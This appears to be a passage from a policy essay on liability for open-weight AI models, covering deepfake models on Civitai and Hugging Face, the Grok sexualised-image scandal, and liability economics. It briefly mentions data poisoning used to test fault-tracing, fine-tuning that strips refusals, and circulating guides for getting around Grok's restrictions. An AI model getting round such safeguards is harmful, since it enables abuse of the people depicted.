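Researchers are developing more detailed methods. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how a model would have behaved if it had skipped a particular stage of its training, and recommends using the result as only one part of an audit. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad behaviour to individual training examples. To test their method, the researchers planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data of three language models and checked whether it ranked those examples as the most likely causes. In a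 real dispute, nobody would know the right answer in advance, so it would be hard to show that the method had identified the correct example. Both approaches probably also need training records that outsiders seldom have.

Investigators must first identify the model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to work out a model's ancestry from its weights. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods are less reliable when a model combines several parents or when someone has deliberately hidden its origin. A developer can also build a hidden mark into the model's outputs, but common changes such as fine-tuning and compression can make the mark undetectable.

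A written record would take much less work. Zhang's duty to keep records could require a fine-tuner to note the exact version of the base model, the data it added, its training settings and its test results. Honest companies could easily comply, and customers would not have to intercept network traffic to learn what a product like Composer 2 is built on. But the record is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and an anonymous hobbyist may not keep one. In theory, a developer could use cryptography to prove that it did not train on certain data, but this still takes too much computation for large models.

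Logs help locate a fault within a finished product. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) notes that, in chains of AI agents where different organisations control different steps, a full record of a run locates faults much better than the outputs alone. In case B, a useful log would contain the patient's question, all the instructions, the model version, any documents the chatbot consulted, and its answer before filtering. Perhaps no single company has all of this. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions to a model but cannot see what the others have added. A biased answer could come from one organisation's instructions, another's, or the combination.

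A log may also show where the wrong dose first appeared but not why the weights produced it. If a user runs the model at home, there may be no log.

### Who can take which precaution

| Precaution | Who can take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep hazardous material out of the original training | Base developer | Works for some fields of knowledge, but probably not for sexual images |
| Test a worst-case version before publication | Base developer | Cannot cover every later modification |
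| Withhold the weights or widen access in stages | Base developer | Ends once the weights are public |
| Check the data added in fine-tuning | Fine-tuner | Harmless-looking data can still weaken safeguards |
| Test the modified model before supplying it | Fine-tuner | May not know how customers will use it |
| Record what changed and from which version | Fine-tuner | Depends on the fine-tuner's honesty |
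| Test the original model on a particular subject | Either | A base developer cannot foresee every subject |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Either | Later training can remove the refusals |
| Supply filters and warnings for others to use | Either | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |

Where either party can act, the one that can do so at lower cost usually should. A base developer can test general medical knowledge once for everyone who builds on the model, while a fine-tuner is better placed to test the particular medicines its customers ask about. An application provider can do some of this testing too, and only it can test the finished product.

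This division works reasonably well for case B. Everyone in that chain wants correct doses, and each company can take precautions that the others cannot. The base developer would have to test the model and disclose its known weaknesses before release, but would not have to answer for errors that a fine-tuner introduced later.

Case A is harder because the fine-tuner wants the harmful result. Zhang's rules would place blame on the right person, but a duty to test and keep records will not restrain someone who uploads an adapter anonymously to produce that result. That leaves the base developer's choices before release, and so far there is little evidence that any of them, short of withholding the weights, would have prevented the image. Holding the developer liable would then amount to penalizing it for publishing the weights at all. Hazardous biology is different because thorough filtering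 costs little and withstands a good deal of tampering, so a court or regulator could fairly treat failure to filter as a lack of care.

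## What repositories, hosts and platforms can prevent

A fine-tuner who wants to make the sexual image in case A can train away the base developer's safeguards and ignore any duty to test. Regulators can more easily find the repository that distributes the adapter, the host that runs it, and the platform where the picture spreads. People disagree about whether controls on these companies prevent harm or just send users to another site or to their own computers. The best evidence comes from the model-sharing site Civitai, which banned models of real people in 2025, and from the Grok scandal of early 2026.

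### Deepfake models for anyone to download

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured the supply of such models before Civitai's ban. It used the public details of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". The tag almost always meant that the model produced photorealistic images of a real person. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person, and according to one online tutorial, training took 15 minutes.

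Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. But the tag also covered people who were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then labelled by hand 15,349 of the more popular variants of two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197.

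The number of models meant for sexual images is harder to establish. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and far fewer with explicit terms, but they had a reason to hide a sexual purpose because Civitai prohibited suggestive portrayals of real people. The researchers generated no images, on ethical grounds. The download figure doesn't measure the number of victims or images, since one download can be used to make thousands of images or none.

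Both sites already had rules against much of this. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rule applied only to the sample pictures on the site, not to what a model could generate after someone downloaded it. Civitai seemed to enforce its ban on photorealistic models of children much better. The researchers found no such models, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. A repository can apparently keep out a category of model if it looks for it, although some uploaders may have disguised theirs.

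The study also suggests that enforcement would have the most effect against repeat uploaders. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Half the accounts had posted a single model each, so the other half had supplied 96 per cent of the total. Banning repeat uploaders would therefore remove most of the supply, provided they could not return under new names. Cutting off their income would achieve much less, because the models had earned only about $1,500 in tips in total, so few people can have made them for the money. The site itself, however, needed its customers to be able to pay by card.

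### What happened when Civitai lost its card processor

Payment companies began to press Civitai in spring 2025. The site first stopped uploaders from earning money on content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for the credits they spent on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

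In *Policy Update* (2025), a notice dated 22 May, Civitai announced a full ban on models and images depicting real people, even if the content was innocuous. It said specialist payment companies required the ban before they would continue talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

Many uploaders moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which then "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment companies (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users also uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

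These events come close to a natural experiment, because one large site changed its rules while others, at first, did not. The 5,000 models on Hugging Face equal about 15 per cent of the number of "Celebrity" models on Civitai five months before the ban. If the harm had simply moved, the number would probably be larger. Casual users probably also find such models less easily on a general repository than on a site with a celebrity tag and a built-in image generator.

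But this is weak evidence that the ban reduced harm. The 15 per cent figure excludes Tensor.Art and private groups, and it doesn't measure how often people downloaded the models from their new hosts. Civitai lost its card payments the week it announced the ban, just as Congress was making it a crime to publish such images, so nobody can separate the effects. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. The most important figure, the number of women whose pictures people abused before and after the ban, is missing and would be very hard to collect because much of the activity takes place on private computers.

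The payment companies had more influence than any single repository because they serve many sites. A model removed from one site can be reposted in fewer places if other sites depend on the same card networks. California's AB 621 uses a similar method against deepfake websites, but it requires evidence about a particular website, whereas the payment companies' demands forced Civitai to remove harmless portraits as well.

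### Different tools at each layer

| Layer | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight repository | Remove models, approve each download, check ages and identities, ask for proof of consent | Disguised models, earlier downloads, other sites |
| Inference host | Filter requests and outputs, keep logs, ban accounts | Requests worded to avoid the filter, models that people run elsewhere |
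| Platform | Detect and label generated images, remove posts and copies, ban accounts | Private messages, websites that welcome such images |

A repository can restrict a model to approved accounts, which is called gating. Checking users' ages would keep some children away from sexual models but would not help the woman in case A if the user is an adult. Checking uploaders' identities would help her more, because it would make bans harder to evade and give her someone to sue. It would also end anonymity for researchers and hobbyists who have done nothing wrong, so it seems best to limit these checks to people who upload models that depict real people or produce sexual images.

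Hawkins and colleagues suggest that repositories ask for evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. This is practical because the repository only has to know whom the model depicts, not what people will do with it. But the rule wouldn't cover the adapter in case A, which depicts nobody in particular because it makes sexual images of anyone whose photograph the user supplies. A repository would have to ban that adapter for its purpose, which the uploader can leave out of the description.

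Hugging Face's practice shows that having a rule is not enough without enforcement. After a journalist sent the company links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that most of the uploaders Transformer had identified still appeared to have their accounts. Because few people supply most of these models, leaving the accounts open looks like a mistake.

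An inference host has much better information because it receives the prompts and produces the outputs. OctoML, for example, once ran Civitai's image generator on Amazon's servers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that users requested sexual images of real people, and that OctoML executives had said some of the output "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies tightened their controls only after journalists had investigated, so access to the evidence was not enough to make the host act.

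One company can be both repository and host. Hugging Face's Spaces let people run models on its site without downloading them, so Hugging Face can hardly argue that it only stores files there. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested the most popular Spaces for editing images and found lax safeguards against intimate imagery, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

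Filters don't help when the host's whole business is making such images. The EU's ban on these services took effect on 2 December 2026, and that afternoon nine of the ten leading "nudification" websites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the result is consistent with the usual difficulty of enforcing a judgment or a fine abroad. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

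The Commission has therefore turned to companies it can reach, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading on their services, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). An app store or social network can make a foreign website much harder to find, though it cannot shut the site down.

Someone who runs a model on a private computer avoids the host, and also avoids the repository once they have downloaded the model. They still need a platform if they want a large audience. This makes the platform the last common point of control for open-weight models, though it can act only after someone has made the image. It also can't help if the user sends the image to the victim's colleagues in a private message or posts it on a website devoted to such material. Hawkins and colleagues cite one deepfake pornography site with up to 17 million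 hits a month.

Automatic detection is a poor substitute for victims' complaints, because sexual deepfakes are a tiny share of what people post. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1,000 are sexual deepfakes, and its software catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everything else. It would correctly flag 950 images and wrongly flag 9,990, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. Once a victim has reported an image, searching for identical copies is far more accurate than trying to detect new deepfakes. Labelling an image as AI-generated does little for the victim, since a sexual picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is artificial.

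Repositories, hosts and platforms can do less about the wrong dose in case B. The patient reads the answer privately, so no platform is involved, and a repository can't easily tell which models give dangerous doses. The inference host could search its logs for dangerous answers, but the firm that sells the chatbot is better placed to know which answers are safe.

### Grok: one corporate group at every layer

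In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised versions of photographs of real people. Grok posted many of the results on X. The same corporate group trained and ran the model, sold the product and owned the platform, so nobody had to work out which company was responsible.

Estimates of the number of images vary with what they count. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. LexisNexis (2026) reports the Center's own estimate of three million images of women and children within days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 were child sexual abuse images.

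Grok's developer, xAI, announced technical restrictions in January. A company that had only published its model's weights could not have imposed them. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). By then SpaceX, the parent company, had told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded 460 million euros.

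**The European Union.** On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. It would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X had sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). More than ten months later, the Commission had not reached a decision.

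Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. A company can thus divide responsibility within its own group by treating the model and the platform as separate services in its risk reports. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule this out. She also doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing law. The new ban does, however, cover small websites, which are not subject to the duties for very large platforms.

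**Brazil.** The authorities moved faster and did not wait for Congress to pass an AI law. On 20 January, the federal prosecutors (MPF), the consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection authority (ANPD) issued a joint recommendation to X, based partly on the Consumer Defence Code. According to IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil*, they asked X to stop generating sexualised images of children, and of adults who had not consented.

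X said it had acted, but Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, an entry in a technology policy database, records that on 11 February the authorities found no evidence that X's measures worked. Their own preliminary tests suggested that new images were still being generated. They ordered X to prevent such images in every version of Grok and to document the results within five business days. The prosecutors also required monthly reports. Asking for proof was sensible, because a regulator cannot judge a filter from a company's description of it.

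In late November, after these orders, Brazil's data protection authority, Justice Ministry and Federal Police were still checking AI platforms' safeguards as reports of child sexual exploitation increased, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026). The Brazilian government has published a monitoring plan that also covers app stores. In January, Indonesia had become the first country to block Grok entirely, TRT World reported.

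**The United States.** The federal duty to remove intimate images did not begin until May, so in January American victims had to rely mainly on the courts. xAI faces several lawsuits, one of which alleges that it failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". In July xAI itself sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). A user who does this is plainly at fault, but that doesn't show that the company took reasonable care, and courts can hold both responsible.

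The Grok episode shows the limits of a better division of responsibility. Regulators knew whom to address, and the company could change the model, the filters and the platform at any time. Regulators still had to establish what the safeguards did and wait for slow procedures to finish. The company also took too little care beforehand, even though it controlled every layer. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

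### Removal on request and free expression

A platform can remove an image after a complaint while knowing very little about how someone made it. A duty to do so therefore works equally well whether the image came from Grok, a foreign website or an open-weight model run at home. But the victim has to find the image first, and others may have saved it by then.

The American duty under the Take It Down Act had applied for only about six months by early December 2026. Wired found deepfakes on Grok's website in June, after the duty began, so the law had not cleared even prominent sites of such images. This does not prove a breach, because the 48-hour limit starts only when the platform receives a valid request, and the people depicted may not have made one. It would therefore be better to judge the law by the number of valid requests, how quickly platforms acted on them, and how many lawful images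 they removed by mistake than by the number of images still online.

Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful images by mistake. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty, while the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, removing the image is usually the safe choice. Someone could abuse the process to suppress a news photograph or an adult performer's own work, and the Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for restoring it.

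Experience with repositories gives this objection some support, although no removal statute prompted the deletions. Civitai deleted innocent portraits along with sexual models because keeping them threatened its payments. Hugging Face removed models that imitated the singing voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. A Hugging Face co-founder justified one removal by saying that models for "political purposes" broke the terms of some underlying software. Intermediaries under pressure can remove too much and be inconsistent about whose image they protect.

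But the Act covers only a narrow class of material. An obvious cartoon of a politician falls outside it, for example, because nobody would mistake it for a real picture. Wrongly removing a lawful picture is also easier to correct than leaving up a fabricated one, because a platform can restore what it removed but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have saved. For sexual images, that justifies removing the picture before hearing objections, as long as someone does hear them. The EU already makes hosts give reasons for a removal. American law could add a right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests without making victims wait longer.

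The case for quick removal is weaker for model files. An adapter may have lawful uses, and deleting it affects everyone who builds on it, so a repository should have time to examine a disputed one. But it needs little time if the uploader advertises the model for undressing real people.

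## Whether liability makes base developers safer or drives them away

The developer of an open-weight model has to take most of its precautions before release, so a liability rule has to influence the developer while it is deciding what to publish. Supporters of liability expect developers to test more carefully if they may have to pay for later harm, while opponents expect them to stop publishing weights.

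a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a policy post from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the case against. If developers have to pay when others misuse their tools, they will try to limit what others can do with them, and an open licence gives up that control. They may also remove useful features, and small companies may be unable to afford lawsuits that large ones survive. The firm invests in such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument deserves an answer anyway.

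### How much to release and how carefully

Economists distinguish how safely a company does something (its level of care) from how much of it the company does (its level of activity). Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shop because it is prettier. Even if he drives carefully, the extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but few courts would call his choice of route negligent. Under strict liability he would pay for any accident, so he would take the longer route only if it was worth the extra risk to others.

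Strict liability makes a base developer factor in the harm that remains even after careful testing when it decides how many models to release and how openly. But most of the benefits of an open-weight model go to people other than its developer.

Suppose testing a model costs 1 and leaves an expected harm of 8. Publishing the weights earns the developer 3, by attracting customers to its paid service, and gives everyone else benefits worth 20. The release therefore has a net value to society of 14. Under fault liability, the developer tests the model, publishes it and gains 2. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm and would lose 6, so it keeps the weights private. If the benefits to others were only 2, the release would leave society worse off by 4, and strict liability would rightly prevent it. A closed developer can charge for much more of its model's value, so strict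 liability is less likely to stop a worthwhile release.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets a court consider these wider benefits. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that courts applying negligence consider only precautions, so a developer could escape liability for releasing a dangerous model if no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is good in principle, but a jury would have to estimate what an open model is worth to thousands of strangers, which is much harder than deciding whether its developer skipped a test.

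Fear of liability could even encourage open release. If a criminal runs downloaded weights, the victim may be unable to prove which model was involved, whereas the developer's own service may have logs of the use. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, the developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a court will find the open release careless.

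Liability can also discourage testing. Test results may help a developer show that it took care, but they may also prove that it knew of a danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make this worse, because it would make evidence that a model can cause harm more costly to the company that holds it. This is one of his main reasons for wanting regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks.

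### When the loss exceeds the developer's assets

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model might cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million. The table shows the cost of each choice under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

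| Safety programme | Probability of disaster | Developer's expected payment | Programme plus expected payment | Programme plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Fault liability can improve on this if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend 50 and owe nothing rather than face a total of 60.

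Ramakrishnan thinks fault liability would also give the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. But on these figures, a developer that only compares expected costs would not spend 200 to avoid liability, because it expects to pay only 100 even if it takes no precautions. A company that particularly fears bankruptcy might spend more. For the largest risks, though, the law probably has to require the precautions directly.

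### What happened to medical implants

The closest evidence on whether suppliers leave comes from another industry. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, which contained a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had much more money. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, according to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

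DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a January 1993 letter to customers, which Galasso and Luo reproduce in an appendix, the company blamed "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers too. In an industry survey from the period, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

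To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures and lawsuits had occurred. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. It fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that much of the decline came from the loss of supplies, not just from lower demand for implants. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall, because they earned nearly all their money in other markets.

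In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It lets a court dismiss a supplier that neither made nor sold the finished implant, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog. The act does not protect suppliers whose material was itself defective. A year later supply had improved only modestly, according to Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials*, but implant patenting recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence, because manufacturers had also found other materials and offered suppliers more protection by contract.

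They expect similar withdrawals where a large supplier serves many markets, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict. They give AI as a natural example. In case B, for instance, a small firm sells the health chatbot. If it could not pay a harmed patient, the patient would seek compensation from a richer company further up the supply chain.

The developer of an open-weight model may have even less reason to stay in the market than DuPont had, because it earns nothing from most of the products that others build. DuPont could also leave one small market and keep the rest, but a developer cannot keep published weights out of medical products. Its only sure way to avoid medical claims is to withhold the model from everyone.

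However, a withdrawal would probably hurt application providers less than it hurt implant makers. Earlier models would remain available, and a firm could turn to another developer or pay for a closed model. A base model can also produce the dangerous dose itself, whereas DuPont supplied a general-purpose plastic and warned that it was not made for medical use. The 1998 act is therefore a good precedent for protecting a developer from other companies' mistakes, but not from its own.

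Lawsuits against the company that made the defective product seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During litigation, a defendant was about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications in other categories were unaffected, those in the same category recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the devices that firms introduced during and after it were safer. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, which would span many generations of AI models. Still, the two studies together suggest that the danger of withdrawal is greatest when victims sue a supplier that earned almost nothing from the product.

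### Little sign of withdrawal so far

Open releases have continued while lawsuits against AI companies have multiplied. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American laboratory resumed releasing open-weight models over the summer. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, two weeks after California sued OpenAI.

Developers can have strong commercial reasons to publish model weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to Scientific American. Publishing the weights let other companies serve some of that demand. A developer in this position may accept some legal risk. But no court has held a developer liable merely for publishing weights, so these releases are weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

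There is also little evidence on whether open-weight developers are less careful than closed ones. The documentation review described earlier included no closed models for comparison. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. That finding measures openness rather than care, and closed developers seldom publish such details either. A fair comparison would run the same tests on both groups' models.

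### Judgments against developers abroad

Liability can influence a developer only if a court can make it pay, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days.

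Someone who wins a judgment against Moonshot in the United States, the EU or Brazil can try to seize any property it has there. Otherwise they have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts do this only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and China has no such treaty with the United States, although it has them with several EU countries. Foreign revenue makes a judgment easier to collect. If Moonshot agreed to share revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, a successful claimant could ask an American court to order those companies to pay the claimant what they owed Moonshot. A foreign judgment poses little risk to a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing abroad.

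The claim then falls on the companies that the claimant can reach. The EU's rule on importers helps the claimant if another company brings a finished foreign product into the EU. If a European firm downloads the weights and builds its own product, the rule gives the claimant no additional company to pursue, because that firm is already the manufacturer. The firm, and sometimes its inference host, would have to pay with little hope of recovering the money from the developer.

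American developers would therefore bear a cost that their Chinese competitors largely avoid. If this led Amazon to stop publishing weights, many users would probably switch to Kimi, and victims would be no better protected. Joint and several liability partly corrects the imbalance, because an application provider that might have to pay the base developer's share has a reason to choose a developer it can sue, or one that agrees to share the loss.

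Regulators also find closed models easier to control, because the developer can still disable them, which it cannot do after publishing a model's weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

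### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Companies can also shift the cost of liability by contract. An "as is" licence, for example, can make it harder for the application provider to recover its losses from the base developer, so the provider may bear a loss that a court would otherwise have divided between them.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against certain copyright claims. This promise gives an injured outsider no claim of their own, and it doesn't cover harm such as a wrong dose because it is limited to copyright. Indemnities can also protect the supplier. After the DuPont cases, many of the suppliers that stayed in the implant market required manufacturers to indemnify them and to prove that the manufacturers had enough insurance. A developer that lets anyone download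 its weights has no opportunity to demand these terms.

Insurers could reward safety by charging careful companies less, but some are now excluding AI from their policies instead. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from American businesses' general liability insurance (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and no replacement cover from insurers with ordinary state licenses.

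That is still a small number for a country with millions of businesses. Other policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether they cover it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

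The exclusions also affect base developers. If the firm in case B is uninsured and cannot pay, the patient has more reason to sue the companies that supplied the model, as Vitek's patients sued DuPont. Insurance for application providers would therefore protect base developers as well as victims.

### Safe harbours, compulsory insurance and strict liability for severe harms

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. If the condition were documented testing, developers would have less reason to avoid finding problems. a16z proposes a narrower rule that would give a developer liability protection for its report if it promptly reported a model's failure to a federal agency. This is sensible if it only stops claimants from using the report against the developer. Complete immunity would leave victims uncompensated, and a developer could do the minimum on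 a checklist and ignore any danger the list left out. It would be better to protect developers from punitive damages and from claims over other companies' modifications if they test their models and publish the results. They would remain liable for defects in the original model.

a16z also wants courts to presume that users are responsible for unlawful material they request, unless the developer is clearly at fault. This suits case A, where the user did wrong, but the woman gains little if the user cannot pay. It has no bearing on case B, where the patient asked an innocent question. The firm further proposes caps on damages and making each company pay only its own share. These limits would reassure developers, but largely at the expense of victims, who would go without any insolvent company's share.

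Compulsory insurance would address the problem of developers that cannot pay. Suppose that strict liability applied in Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, and that insurers charged what they expected to pay out, with lower premiums for safer developers. The comprehensive programme would become the developer's cheapest choice once its assets and insurance together exceeded $37.5 billion. Insurers that exclude generative AI from ordinary policies are unlikely to offer that much, and if none did, requiring it would amount to a ban. The requirement would also be hard to impose on a foreign developer or a hobbyist. Compulsory insurance seems more practical for firms that sell medical chatbots, because the losses are smaller and a regulator can find the seller.

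Strict liability limited to severe harms, as the Future of Life Institute proposes for catastrophes, would not affect most open releases. It would make developers think harder about publishing very dangerous models. But they would have only a weak incentive to prevent harm that far exceeds their assets. Ramakrishnan adds that it is hard to define which capabilities are dangerous enough. For example, a model that can find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders.

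For clear failures, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, Ramakrishnan proposes a middle course within negligence law. A jury could find the developer careless from the failure alone, or the court could require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Either rule would spare the victim from reconstructing the developer's testing, and a careful developer would still have a defence. A base developer should also have a defence if it can show that the failure appeared only after someone else modified its model.
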